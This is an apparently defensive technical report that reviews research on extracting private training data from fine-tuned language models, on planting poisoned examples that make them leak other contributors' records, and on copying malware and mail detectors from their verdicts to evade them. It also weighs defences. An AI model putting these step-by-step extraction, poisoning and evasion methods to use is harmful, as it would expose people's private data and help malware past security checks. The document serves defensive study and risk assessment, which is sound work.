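The prompts are written as if the attacker has a redacted copy of the training text. A business partner who receives redacted incident reports might have one, but a stranger would have to guess how the records begin.

Some of the matches could also be guesses. An item counted as a match if it occurred anywhere in the training set, even if it was unrelated to the prompt. The vulnerability model's 19.23% for ports corresponds to 10 out of 52, and the 1.92% and 7.69% that remained under two versions of the researchers' defence correspond to 1 and 4 out of 52. If the dataset did contain 52 different ports, the model named ten of them, and anyone who works with networks could list ten common ports from memory. Batan Arachchige and colleagues attribute the higher port figures to values, such as port 80, that recur in many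 records.

The researchers report no leakage figure for an untuned Llama-2-7B given the same prompts, which would have shown how many items the model could produce without the fine-tuning data. The threat reports were public, so Llama's original training text could have included some of them. Fine-tuning also computed the loss only on the answers, which for the technique model were technique codes. If the addresses were in the descriptions, fine-tuning never directly trained that model to reproduce them.

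The figures for IP and email addresses are harder to explain as guesses and suggest that the models had memorised something. But fine-tuning may not have caused this, so 12% to 22% can't be taken as the share of the firm's own secrets that a tuned model would reveal.

### The effect of repetition

The email experiment by Al Sahili and colleagues gives clearer evidence about fine-tuning. They trained LoRA adapters for two models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on the Enron emails, a public collection from the bankrupt energy company. They placed 2,000 samples that each contained a phone number among 14,500 ordinary emails. Half of these samples appeared once and the rest two to five times. They then gave each model the text before a phone number and checked whether it produced the exact number.

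| Model | Number seen once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

This experiment doesn't report results for an untuned model either, and both models may have seen Enron emails before fine-tuning. But numbers memorised earlier would not become easier to extract just because the researchers repeated them more often. The steep rise is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning caused much of the leakage. The figures for a single appearance are less certain, because the same number could also appear in the signatures of other emails.

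At the firm, the backup server's address appears in an alert every night, so a year of data contains it about 365 times. The firm's model also has 8 billion parameters, more than those in the experiment. In a separate test on pre-training data, Al Sahili and colleagues found that a model with 125 million parameters correctly continued 20% of passages, while one with 6 billion continued 71%. However, the benchmark's designers had chosen passages that were fairly easy to extract.

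### Later training can revive old memories

A model that no longer reproduces a record may still retain enough of it for an attacker to recover. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron collection. After further training on unrelated text, the models recalled fewer of the pairs.

The attacker in this study has the resulting model and can fine-tune it, but has none of the private pairs. The attack has three steps:

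1. Ask the model for people's email addresses and collect its answers, right or wrong.
2. Keep the 50 answers to which the model gives the highest probability.
3. Train a new adapter on those 50 answers and ask again.

Across six models, this recovered between 6 and 21 more addresses out of 100. On one version of GPT-2, the number rose from 42 to 63. The researchers then applied the same adapters to a matched model that had never seen the 100 target pairs. It produced 13 correct addresses both with and without the adapters, so they had not simply taught the model to guess better. A model can therefore work out 13 of the 100 Enron addresses from people's names without having seen the pairs.

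The attack recovered far less when the researchers replaced email addresses with random strings. Access keys are usually random, so they may be safer from this attack than user names that follow a pattern. The attack also gained almost nothing after the researchers used an unlearning method aimed at the target pairs. Recovery went from 71.0% to 71.3% in one test and stayed at 32.0% in another.

The attacker needs the model's weights or permission to fine-tune it, so at the firm the attacker would have to be one of its engineers or someone who has stolen the adapter. The result also matters for routine maintenance. If each month's training continues from last month's adapter, the model could reproduce a record in June that it failed to reproduce in May. Starting from the clean base model every month prevents this, provided the firm has also removed old records from the training data.

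### Planted examples that expose other people's records

Poisoning can also increase leakage. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a model that its owner fine-tunes on questions and answers from many contributors. An attacker who wants to recover other contributors' questions submits an ordinary question with its answer, then a second example that asks for a question on the same topic and gives the first question as the answer. Training on such examples teaches the model to respond to a topic with a question from its training data, and this behaviour extends to questions that other people contributed.

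The researchers used 5,040 genuine examples for fine-tuning, then measured the share of training questions that a model reproduced almost word for word. They also measured an untuned model as a control.

| Model and data | Untuned | Fine-tuned on clean data | With 50 planted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 0.04% | 2.38% | 8.84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics and coding | 0.00% | 1.90% | 5.85% |

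Fine-tuning therefore caused nearly all of the leakage, and planted examples making up 1% of the data more than tripled it. Filters missed most of these examples. In a test with 100 planted examples, the best anomaly detector caught 39% of them, and most of the examples it flagged were not planted. A language model that judged the quality of each example caught 4%.

These percentages don't measure how many usable addresses would leak. The "almost word for word" matches allowed small differences, and in one of them a limit of 3,000 had become 30. A similar error in an IP address would make it useless to an intruder. The attack also took about 40,000 model outputs, which the firm would probably notice if they all came through one analyst's account.

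The attack worked best when the attacker wrote both the request and the answer. In that case, 100 planted examples raised the Qwen model's leakage on mathematics to 8.44%, compared with only 3.49% when a chatbot wrote the answers. At the firm, an attacker would need an analyst's account or a job at the night-time company to write the answers. The study's setup would most closely match a model that several companies train on their pooled threat reports, where each contributor could try to extract the others' data.

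Furukawa and Oprea calculated the loss over both questions and answers in their main experiments. Limiting it to the answers reduced leakage, though planted examples still increased leakage in most cases. The firm can easily make the same change to its training settings, but it should still treat any explanations it trains on as text the model could repeat.

### Removing duplicates and secrets before training

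Removing duplicates makes memorisation less likely. In the Enron experiment, phone numbers that appeared once were about half as easy to extract as those that appeared five times. But at least a third of the numbers that appeared once were still extracted, so removing duplicates can't be the firm's only protection. Deleting repeated alerts also leaves values that recur across different alerts. Batan Arachchige and colleagues consider removing those values impractical because it would take useful information out of the data.

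Redaction removes the secret itself. General tools look for names and familiar formats but miss variants. Microsoft's free tool Presidio, for example, missed some IP addresses that threat reports had written with brackets between the numbers to prevent clicks. The firm knows its own secrets, so it can search the training data for every machine, user and address in its inventory, and use pattern matching for passwords and keys.

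Blanking out addresses would damage a triage model, which needs to distinguish, for example, a large transfer from the backup server. The firm can instead replace each address with a role, such as "backup server" or "designer's laptop". This works only if the firm makes the same replacement in new alerts before they reach the model and keeps the list of roles up to date. The model would still lose patterns specific to one machine, unless the firm gives that machine its own role.

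Redaction can leave enough context to identify someone. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites work in which attackers reconstructed redacted names from the surrounding text. Some secrets also contain no name or number to redact, such as an analyst's remark that nobody watches the firm's test network at weekends.

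### Separate models for people with different access

*Position*, a 2025 Microsoft paper by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, argues that only access control can reliably prevent leakage between employees. Under its rule, people may use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training set. The model can still repeat its training data, but only to people who already had access to it.

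Under this rule, a firm must choose between training a model on more documents and letting more people use it. Suppose the firm has 400,000 past alerts. Its six analysts are allowed to read all of them, while ten people at the company that covers the night shift are allowed to read 300,000, but not the 100,000 that concern directors and personnel staff. The firm can train a model on all 400,000 alerts for the six analysts, or on the 300,000 for all 16 people.

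If an administrator has no preference, Bhatt and colleagues propose choosing the model with the largest product of people and documents. This product is 2.4 million for the first model and 4.8 million for the second, so the administrator would choose the second. The firm might reasonably disagree, because an attack on a director's computer could matter more than serving the night-time company. It could also train two adapters on the same base model, but would then have to test both every month.

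Finding the best combination becomes extremely slow in a large organisation. The proposed shortcut takes each existing access list, collects the documents that everyone on it may read, and adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. Microsoft uses an initial version in its Copilot Tuning product, so the paper's criticism of other defences comes from a company that sells this one.

The rule would stop the firm's triage model from writing automatic replies to employees who report suspicious mail, since none of them may read the alerts it was trained on. The rule doesn't keep out an intruder with an analyst's account, but that intruder can already open the original records. It also depends on accurate access lists, and many organisations have folders that far too many people can open.

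### Filtering the output

Batan Arachchige and colleagues built a two-part filter. A classifier refuses queries that seem to ask for sensitive items, and a redactor rewrites the answers to the rest. A second language model does both jobs, guided by a few worked examples, so the firm wouldn't have to retrain its own model.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the filter reduced leakage by a reported average of 92.04% for the vulnerability model and 93.84% for the technique model, though averaging the figures for individual categories gives results one or two percentage points lower. No IP or email addresses got through, but more than 5% of software versions did. With Mistral-7B, which the firm could run itself, the average reductions were 73% and 71%.

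The classifier needs the redactor as a backup because, even with GPT-4o mini, it missed 10.4% of intrusive queries on one dataset and 4.3% on the other. It also refused 1.6% and 10.0% of harmless queries, respectively. Together, the classifier and redactor added 2.28 seconds to each answer, or about 41 minutes of processing for the firm's 1,090 daily alerts. A larger drawback is that the stronger GPT-4o mini version would send unredacted answers to OpenAI.

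The filter also removes every sensitive item it finds, including the address an analyst needs for the investigation. For triage, the firm could use a simpler rule that removes any address, user or machine name that appears in the answer but not in the current alert. This rule needs no second language model, though it would miss secrets in ordinary prose and remove some useful references to related machines. None of these studies tested such a rule.

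### Differential privacy

Differentially private training limits how much any single record can change the result. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails, and should be far below one divided by the number of records.

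Suppose one alert contains a laptop's internal address, and S is the set of outcomes in which an attacker's queries reveal it. If the firm leaves the alert out of the training set, the attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of getting the address by luck. The table shows the highest chance the definition allows when the alert is included and δ is also one in a million.

| ε | Address in one alert | Address in five alerts |
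|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 in a million | 7.8 in a million |
| 1 | 3.7 in a million | 234 in a million |
| 3 | 21 in a million | No useful limit |
| 8 | 0.3% | No useful limit |

The last column is weaker because the guarantee covers only one record at a time. To remove the address completely, the firm would have to take out all five alerts that contain it, and the limit loosens with each one. For the backup server, which appears in hundreds of alerts, even a small ε gives little protection. Bhatt and colleagues raise this objection about company data in general, since a secret project may appear in thousands of related documents.

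The usual training method for protecting individual records calculates each record's effect on the weights, shrinks any effect above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. This takes more computation and usually reduces accuracy, probably most on rare attacks, as with partitioned training.

### Two models that check each other

Segal and colleagues developed a method that comes with a mathematical bound and, in their tests, cost little accuracy. It relies on a secret being in only one half of the training data. The firm would fine-tune one model on each half and keep the untuned base model. To choose each token of an answer, the method then works as follows:

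1. Run all three models and divide each token's probability by that model's typical probability, which is the geometric mean over the whole vocabulary. This gives relative probabilities.
2. In each fine-tuned model, keep the ten tokens that account for most of the change from the base model. Replace the relative probabilities of all other tokens with the base model's.
3. For each token, take the lower of the two fine-tuned models' values.
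4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The paper illustrates steps 1, 3 and 4 with an example that has ten possible tokens. One model has memorised a token and gives it a probability of 91%, while the other gives every token 10%. Taking the lower of the two ordinary probabilities for each token and rescaling would leave the memorised token at 53%. Using relative probabilities instead lowers it to 15%.

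For the next token y, the bound is

r(y) / q(y) ≤ (t_r / t_q) · e^k,

where r is the combined model, q is the fine-tuned model that never saw the secret, and t_r and t_q are their typical probabilities. The number k measures how much the two fine-tuned models disagree. It was at most 0.004 for 99% of the prompts in one test, which makes e^k about 1.004. The combined model can then be hardly more likely than q to produce the secret, provided t_r and t_q are close. The researchers expect this for most prompts, but the method doesn't enforce it.

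One test of the method used invented names paired with ten-digit numbers, with 50 passes through the data to encourage memorisation. An attacker recovered the whole number 73% of the time from an ordinary fine-tuned model and less than 0.1% of the time from the combined model. On summaries of mathematics papers, the combined model predicted 50% of tokens correctly in new text, compared with 47% for the ordinary model. But the ordinary model had learned from only half the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the firm would lose by giving up a single model trained on all of it.

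The method needs two adapters and three model runs per token, which is practical at the firm's scale. Splitting the data is harder, because the firm could put all alerts about one laptop in the same half, but the design server exchanges data with almost every computer and will appear in both. Segal and colleagues cite earlier tests in which related methods kept a similar level of protection when up to a third of the data overlapped. Even so, the method seems better suited to secrets that appear once, such as a password typed into the wrong field, than to the addresses of central servers.

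### Measuring leakage with invented records

The firm can measure its own leakage without the doubts that apply to the threat-report study. It invents 200 random equipment numbers and adds 100 of them to training alerts. After training, it gives the model the text that comes before each number and counts how many numbers the model completes correctly. The model cannot have learned the numbers earlier because nobody has published them, and its correct completions among the 100 left out of training show how many it gets right by luck.

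Some of the invented numbers should appear once and others as often as the firm's real addresses do. If the model reproduces none of the 100, the true rate for similar strings could still be as high as 3%. The firm should repeat the test after every training run and remove the invented records from any data analysts use in investigations.

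## How attackers copy a detector from its verdicts

Each verdict reveals how a detector classifies one input, even if the detector never reproduces a training record. An attacker who collects enough verdicts can use them to train a surrogate model, then practise attacks on it.

### From queries to a surrogate

Pearce (2021), in *Zen And The Art Of Adversarial ML*, lists two requirements for extraction: some data to start with, and a way to submit inputs and see the results. The attack then has four steps:

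1. **Choose inputs.** The attacker gathers files, messages or alerts of the kind that the detector judges.
2. **Collect answers.** The attacker submits some of them and records each verdict or score.
3. **Train a surrogate.** The detector's answers serve as the labels, whether or not they are correct.
4. **Compare.** The attacker measures how often surrogate and detector agree on inputs held back from training.

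Attackers can save queries by repeating steps 2 and 3 in rounds and using the surrogate to pick the next inputs. If it already gives a file a 99% probability of being malicious, the detector's verdict will probably teach it little. A file at 50% is worth asking about. A common measure of this uncertainty is the entropy,

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

where p is the surrogate's probability of "malicious". The entropy is 0.69 at 50% and 0.06 at 99%. This approach is called active learning, and *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, lists it among the most widely explored ways to reduce the number of queries.

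Attackers often copy a detector only to prepare to evade it. In *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, Tan, Zhan and colleagues (2025) attack detectors that judge a program by the sequence of actions it takes. They train a surrogate model on the target's outputs, then use it to work out which changes would help malware evade detection.

### Four queries for a model with three features

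In the simplest case, the attacker doesn't need to train anything. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that an attacker can calculate a logistic model exactly from its confidence scores. With three features, such a model computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)),

where p is the score, x₁ to x₃ are the features, and the weights w₁ to w₃ and the constant b are unknown to the attacker. Rearranging gives

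ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b.

Each exact score therefore provides one linear equation. Four unknowns need four equations, so four suitable queries are enough.

A hypothetical mail filter uses three yes-or-no features: whether the sender is unfamiliar, whether the message has a link, and whether it has an attachment.

| Message | Score p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
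| None of the three | 0.0474 | −3.0 | b = −3 |
| Unfamiliar sender only | 0.2689 | −1.0 | w₁ = 2 |
| Link only | 0.1192 | −2.0 | w₂ = 1 |
| Attachment only | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₃ = 1.5 |

The attacker can now predict every other score. A message with all three features would get 0.82, while one with a link and an attachment from a familiar sender would get 0.38. If the filter blocks everything above 0.5, the attacker knows to take over a familiar sender's account before sending a link and an attachment.

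The attacker must choose queries so that none of the four equations follows from the others. If the attacker had asked about a link, an attachment, both and neither, the fourth answer would have followed from the first three, and the weight for unfamiliar senders would still be unknown.

Copying a model with d features takes d + 1 queries, however much data its owner used for training. In tests on several public datasets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and their copies gave the same answer as the original on every input tested. They also trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service and copied them for 3 to 15 cents each.

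More complicated models take more queries to copy. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy matched the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

### When the answer is only yes or no

A verdict without a score shows only which side of the threshold an input falls on. An attacker can still use verdicts to find how high one feature can go before the detector raises an alarm. Each verdict can halve the range that contains that value, so finding it to within a thousandth of the original range takes about ten queries. The attacker then has to do something similar for the other features.

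An attacker also cannot recover the model's scale from labels alone. Doubling b and all the weights in the mail filter would change the scores but none of the verdicts. This hardly matters for evasion, because the attacker only needs to know where the threshold lies.

Hiding a model's scores slows extraction but does not prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to copy logistic models from labels alone, 50 times as many as with scores. A method based on active learning needed only 827, and its copies matched the targets on over 99% of inputs.

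In these tests, the attacker could usually set each feature directly. To query a malware classifier, an attacker has to submit a whole file, and the detector computes the features from it. Tramèr and colleagues found that their active-learning method worked about as well when the model computed its features from the input in one simple step, but a working program is much harder to construct than a row of numbers.

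### An accurate copy and a faithful one

A surrogate can be measured by its accuracy, which is the share of inputs it judges correctly, or by its agreement with the target, which is the share on which it gives the target's answer, errors included. Tramèr and colleagues note that a surrogate can predict the true labels better than the target does and still match the target's answers poorly.

Someone who wants to sell a rival product would prefer an accurate surrogate, but an attacker planning evasion needs one that agrees with the target's verdicts, including the wrong ones. The attacker is looking for malware that the target wrongly passes, and a perfectly accurate surrogate would flag all of it, leading the attacker to discard it.

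High agreement doesn't by itself show that a surrogate has learned the target's errors. If a detector is right about 95% of files, a surrogate that is always right agrees with it 95% of the time without sharing a single error. But the published figures often allow a better check. With two possible labels, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so the share of inputs that both misjudge is

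(1 + g − a − s) / 2,

where g is the agreement, a is the target's accuracy and s is the surrogate's. Suppose the target is right about 950 of 1,000 files and the surrogate about 970. If they agree on 980, they share 30 errors, more than half of the target's 50. If they agree on 920, they share none.

### Scores in the headers of an email

The best-known extraction attack on a security product used the scores that Proofpoint's mail filter wrote into message headers, which mail programs normally hide. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could use these scores to build a copy of the classifier and then write emails that would score well. The entry covers versions of the filter up to 8 September 2019.

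Will Pearce and Nick Landers reported the flaw. According to the case studies page of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, they collected the scores, trained a copy, searched offline for messages that scored well on it, and used the results to get malicious emails past the live filter. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, adds that the filter scored each word and treated a message as spam if its total was too low. An attacker could therefore use a copy to find which words helped a message through.

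INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) with a low severity of 3.7 out of 10. The rating may be low because a leaked score does little harm until somebody uses it. The NVD entry doesn't give the number of messages or how often the copy agreed with the original, so the case shows that extraction worked against a real product but not how much effort it took.

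The 2019 attack on Cylance's malware detector is often discussed alongside this one, but it doesn't seem to have been true model extraction. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as a universal evasion attack. Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, cite a talk on the case as an example of a product whose logs gave attackers too much information. Neither account mentions a surrogate trained on the product's verdicts. The case still shows that an attacker may not need a copy if the product's logs explain its verdicts.

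### Copying classifiers and antivirus products

Rigaki and Garcia ran a much more systematic test, in which the attacker saw only "malicious" or "harmless". They targeted three published malware classifiers and four unnamed leading antivirus products for home users, allowing up to 25,000 queries for each classifier and 4,000 for each antivirus product.

The last column below shows the approximate results of applying the formula for shared errors to their published averages. The result for the second antivirus product is slightly below zero.

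| Target | Target's accuracy | Best agreement | That copy's accuracy | Share of the target's errors copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, boosted trees | 96.50% | 97.83% | 98.02% | 47% |
| SOREL, boosted trees | 98.86% | 99.11% | 99.05% | 53% |
| SOREL, neural network | 98.68% | 98.93% | 98.85% | 53% |
| Antivirus 1 | 98.20% | 97.37% | 99.11% | 2% |
| Antivirus 2 | 99.94% | 99.00% | 99.15% | None |
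| Antivirus 3 | 99.47% | 98.58% | 98.94% | 16% |
| Antivirus 4 | 96.91% | 96.93% | 97.98% | 33% |

An attacker can make a good copy with relatively few queries. The best design reached its highest agreement with the EMBER classifier after about 13,000 queries, although the classifier's owners had trained it on 600,000 files.

The top three rows make the copying look more successful than it was, though, because the best surrogate received each file's true label as an extra input. Repeating that label would have given 96.50% agreement with the EMBER classifier. Another surrogate, made of boosted trees like the target, reached 97.33% agreement without the true label. Its accuracy was 95.71%, lower than the target's, but by the same formula it shared about 73% of the target's errors, so it was probably the more faithful copy.

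The antivirus copies learned much of what they knew from elsewhere. Rigaki and Garcia added a public dataset with true labels to the training and minimised

0.2 × (average loss on public files) + 0.8 × (average loss on files the antivirus had judged).

Without the public data, a similar network agreed with the four products on only 79% to 83% of files. With the data, it agreed on 97% to 99%. This probably explains why the copies shared so few of the products' errors. They had learned to detect malware well, as antivirus products also do.

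Rigaki and Garcia used two automated tools to alter malware until it passed a surrogate, their copy of the product's detector, then scanned it with the real product. With the more effective tool, detection by the first product fell from 89% to about 56%, and by the third from 77% to about 47%. The second product still caught at least 96%, compared with 100% before the changes, and the fourth at least 76%, compared with 82.5%. With internet access, the third caught over 82% and the fourth almost everything, while the first improved only slightly.

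Malware prepared on the free published classifiers did about as well against the antivirus products as malware prepared on the copies, so an attacker in this experiment would have gained little from making a copy. Rigaki and Garcia argue that copies would become more useful over time, because a published classifier is never updated to cover new malware. They also point out that testing directly on an antivirus product is slow (one test had not finished after 24 hours) and, when the product is online, easy for the vendor to notice.

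Results on EMBER alone would be a poor guide to real products. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes the public EMBER model as much easier to evade than modern classifiers and commercial antivirus software. None of the tools tested in the paper seemed able to evade the more advanced classifiers within reasonable limits on time and file size.

### Finding the parts of a file that decide the verdict

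*Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AVHunter, a newer system that uses a separate surrogate for each of 11 antivirus products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky and the open-source ClamAV. Each surrogate predicts both whether the product will flag a file and which small regions of the file will determine that verdict. The researchers trained each surrogate on about 200,000 programs and tested it on another 40,000.

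On average, AVHunter's surrogates agreed with the products on 97.43% of test files. Rigaki and Garcia's two best designs, retrained on the same programs, reached 94.67% and 94.50%. By the formula for shared errors, AVHunter and the better of these earlier designs both copied about 87% of the products' errors, so AVHunter's advantage came from making fewer errors of its own.

A copy can closely match a detector and still be inaccurate. F-Prot, one of the 11 products, classified only 66.22% of the test files correctly. AVHunter's copy of it classified 65.73% correctly, which is poor for a detector, but it agreed with F-Prot on 97.88% of the files and reproduced about 98% of F-Prot's errors.

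The surrogates also found 85.07% of the decisive points that the researchers had identified in the test files. Of the regions they predicted, 64.29% contained such a point, and these regions covered only 0.05% of the bytes. To check that the points were real, the researchers compared them with ClamAV's published detection rules. Where they could locate the part of the file that matched a rule, it overlapped with the decisive points in 97.39% of cases.

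Knowing where a verdict comes from helped evasion far more than a few extra points of agreement would have. When the researchers altered the regions that a surrogate had predicted, the malware passed the real product 83.78% of the time on average, ranging from 75% for ClamAV to 92% for Dr.Web. Two general-purpose tools that used only the surrogates' verdicts succeeded 9.43% and 20.87% of the time.

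Real attacks could succeed less often than the 83.78% suggests. The products only scanned the files, so monitoring the programs as they ran could still have caught them. In a check of 48 altered programs, about 8% no longer worked. The study also concentrated on malware with fewer than 20 decisive points, which made up 93.26% of its samples, and left out files whose verdicts depended on 20 or more.

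The researchers also caused false alarms by copying predicted regions into harmless programs. Nine of the 11 products flagged these programs, 81.33% of the time on average. This could help an attacker plant wrong labels in a malware feed, as in the Bi-Iocane experiments.

AVHunter's copies went out of date more slowly than *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) suggests. That paper argues that attackers have little reason to seek a perfect copy because defenders tune their models daily. For the seven products that AVHunter's researchers could follow, average agreement fell by only 1.59 percentage points in seven months, from 97.53% to 95.94%. The success rate of the altered malware fell by 7.26 points over the same period, and by 16 points against Windows Defender.

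However, the researchers used the same test files throughout, so the small drop shows that the products rarely changed their verdicts on old files. It doesn't show how well a seven-month-old copy would predict verdicts on malware that had appeared since.

### What eight million queries would cost

AVHunter needs many more queries than the earlier attacks. Yang and colleagues report an average of 66.53 queries per malware sample and used 120,573 samples, or about 8 million queries in total.

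The paper doesn't explicitly state whether the 66.53 queries are for one product or all 11, but the other figures suggest they are for one. Finding a single decisive point took 19.20 queries, so 66.53 queries would find about three and a half. If those points were spread over 11 products, there would be about one for every three products, but a product must have at least one decisive point in every file it detects. Copying all 11 products would therefore take about 88 million queries.

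Copying a detector this way is practical when the product runs on the attacker's own computer. The researchers report 1.91 seconds per sample, or about 64 hours for one product, and most of the products set no strict limit on queries. An attacker with only one program to hide would need far fewer queries, since about 67 would locate its decisive points without a surrogate.

A hosted model could also answer 8 million queries in nine days for about $800, at the speed and price that Tramèr and colleagues found at Amazon in 2016. But the owner can limit queries and would see them in the logs. At the engineering firm, 8 million queries would nearly double the number of events that its systems record.

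The slowest route is the firm's automatic reply to employees who report suspicious mail. At the rate assumed earlier, an intruder with ten mailboxes gets 50 verdicts a day this way. The table applies that rate to the published query counts, although those counts come from different kinds of model.

| Copy | Answers needed | Queries | At 50 a day | At ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model, exact | Exact scores | 41 | 1 day | 4 seconds |
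| Logistic model, over 99% agreement | Verdicts | 827 | 17 days | 83 seconds |
| Antivirus product (Rigaki and Garcia) | Verdicts | 4,000 | 80 days | 7 minutes |
| Published malware classifier (Rigaki and Garcia) | Verdicts | 25,000 | 500 days | 42 minutes |
| Antivirus product with decisive regions (AVHunter) | Verdicts | 8 million | 440 years | 9 days |

The firm retrains every month, so an intruder who needed 80 days would collect answers from three or four different models. How much this matters depends on how many verdicts change from one model to the next, which the firm can measure by running several old models on the same messages.

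### A detector tuned inside one organisation

None of these experiments attacked a detector that an organisation had fine-tuned on its own records. In the closest test, Rigaki and Garcia attacked the two SOREL classifiers with files from EMBER. Less than 14% of the EMBER files also appear in the SOREL collection, so the attacker's data differed from the targets' training data. The best agreement fell from about 99% to 96.3% for one classifier and 96.5% for the other.

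That is a small penalty, but the test measured agreement only on the attacker's kind of file. The firm's tuned detector differs from a general one mainly on local files and alerts, which an outsider doesn't have. For example, the nightly backup causes one of the firm's 1,090 daily alerts. A copy of the triage model that missed this exception could still agree with the original on 99.9% of alerts, but it wouldn't help an intruder who planned to imitate the backup.

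AVHunter's results may apply less well to the firm's models. Antivirus products often rely on fixed patterns, which explains why so few bytes could decide a verdict. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that learning-based detection may depend on many more points in a file, which would make those points harder to find. The firm's malware classifier is entirely learning-based. Its triage model reads text, and nobody in these studies tried to locate the words that decide its verdicts.

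Someone who can already read the firm's alert queue is a greater threat. The triage model answers about 1,090 alerts a day, so an intruder with an analyst's account could copy 4,000 verdicts in under four days without sending any queries. The intruder can't choose the inputs, but that may not matter much. In Rigaki and Garcia's antivirus tests with added public data, choosing files at random instead of by active learning lowered the copy's best agreement with the original detector by at most 1.5 percentage points. The intruder would also see the local exceptions as they occur, and could start from the same open-weight base model as the firm.

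The firm can run this attack on itself. It would start from the untuned base model, train a surrogate on 4,000 of the triage model's past verdicts, and measure how often the two models agree on later alerts. Overall agreement would be misleading, because a surrogate that closed every alert would score 83%. The firm would learn more from agreement on the alerts where the tuned and untuned models give different verdicts, because those differences reflect what the triage model learned from the firm's data, and the agreement rate shows how much of that a copy would reveal.

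## Limiting what a detector's answers give away

The engineering firm can decide who gets answers from its detectors, how many they get, how detailed the answers are and how soon they arrive. Each restriction has a drawback, usually that it takes up an analyst's time or frustrates a customer.

### Who may ask, and how often

Unlike a vendor that sells a detector to the public, the firm doesn't have to answer strangers. Only the analysts and the night-time company need answers from its triage model. Its automatic replies go only to employees who report suspicious mail, and the firm can limit them to messages that its own mail server delivered to the reporting employee's mailbox. An intruder could then no longer edit a message inside a mailbox and report the new version, but could still send each version from outside. Employees would also get no automatic reply about something they received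 elsewhere, such as a text message.

A limit on the number of answers does little harm if it is well above normal use. It should apply to the replies employees receive, not the reports they send, because many employees may report messages on the day of a real phishing campaign and analysts need to see every report. Limits are harder for vendors to set, because a customer dealing with an outbreak may need to scan 100,000 files in an afternoon, which looks much like extraction.

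### Scores or verdicts

Analysts use scores to decide which alerts to open first, and a vendor's customers use them to set their own thresholds. Employees who report mail need only a verdict.

In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, copying simple models took about 50 times as many queries when scores were hidden. Results for neural networks vary. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) reports attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits and road signs, using 5 to 50 images per class. Giving the attacker a probability for every class instead of a single label raised the copy's agreement with the original by at most three percentage points. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger effect with 50,000 queries. One attack's copy of a ten-class photo classifier agreed with the original on 81% of test images when the attacker saw probabilities, and on 68% when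 it saw only labels. For a 100-class model, the figures were 55% and 25%. A detector with two verdicts has only one score to hide, so hiding it may give less protection than hiding the scores of a 100-class model.

Scores can help an attacker evade a model even when they hardly improve the attacker's copy of it. In the road-sign tests, 25% of altered images made the target give the attacker's chosen answer when the attacker had labels, compared with 35% when the attacker had probabilities.

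Rounding the scores is a weaker measure. In the mail filter with three features described earlier, rounding to two decimal places turns the four scores into 0.05, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.18. An attacker who solves the equations with these scores gets slightly wrong weights, but the copy still gives the right verdict on all eight possible messages. Rounding to one decimal place turns the first score into 0. The attacker can no longer calculate the constant b from it and would need further queries.

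Random noise has a similar limit. If the firm adds fresh noise to every answer, an attacker can repeat a query n times and average the results, which reduces the noise by a factor of √n. To prevent this, the firm would have to add the same noise each time a query is repeated. Noise also has no effect on attacks that use only verdicts unless it changes some of them, which makes the detector less accurate. Reversing a random 1% of the triage model's verdicts would wrongly close about one more real attack a day.

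### Explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have altered the decision. For an input x, the software looks for another input c that minimises

loss(c) + distance(c, x),

where the loss is small if the model gives c the opposite verdict. The result is an input that resembles x but falls on the other side of the model's boundary.

Suppose the detector raises an alarm because the design server sent 180 megabytes in an hour, and shows an explanation that 130 megabytes would not have triggered it. The attacker learns the threshold from that one answer, whereas finding it from verdicts alone would take about ten queries.

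Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, measured how much counterfactual explanations help an attacker copy neural networks that predict income, credit default and reoffending. The attacker added each explanation to the copy's training data as a second labelled example. The copies agreed with the originals on about 90% or more of test cases after 250 queries, and on 92% to 99% after 1,000. Several explanations per query improved the copies further.

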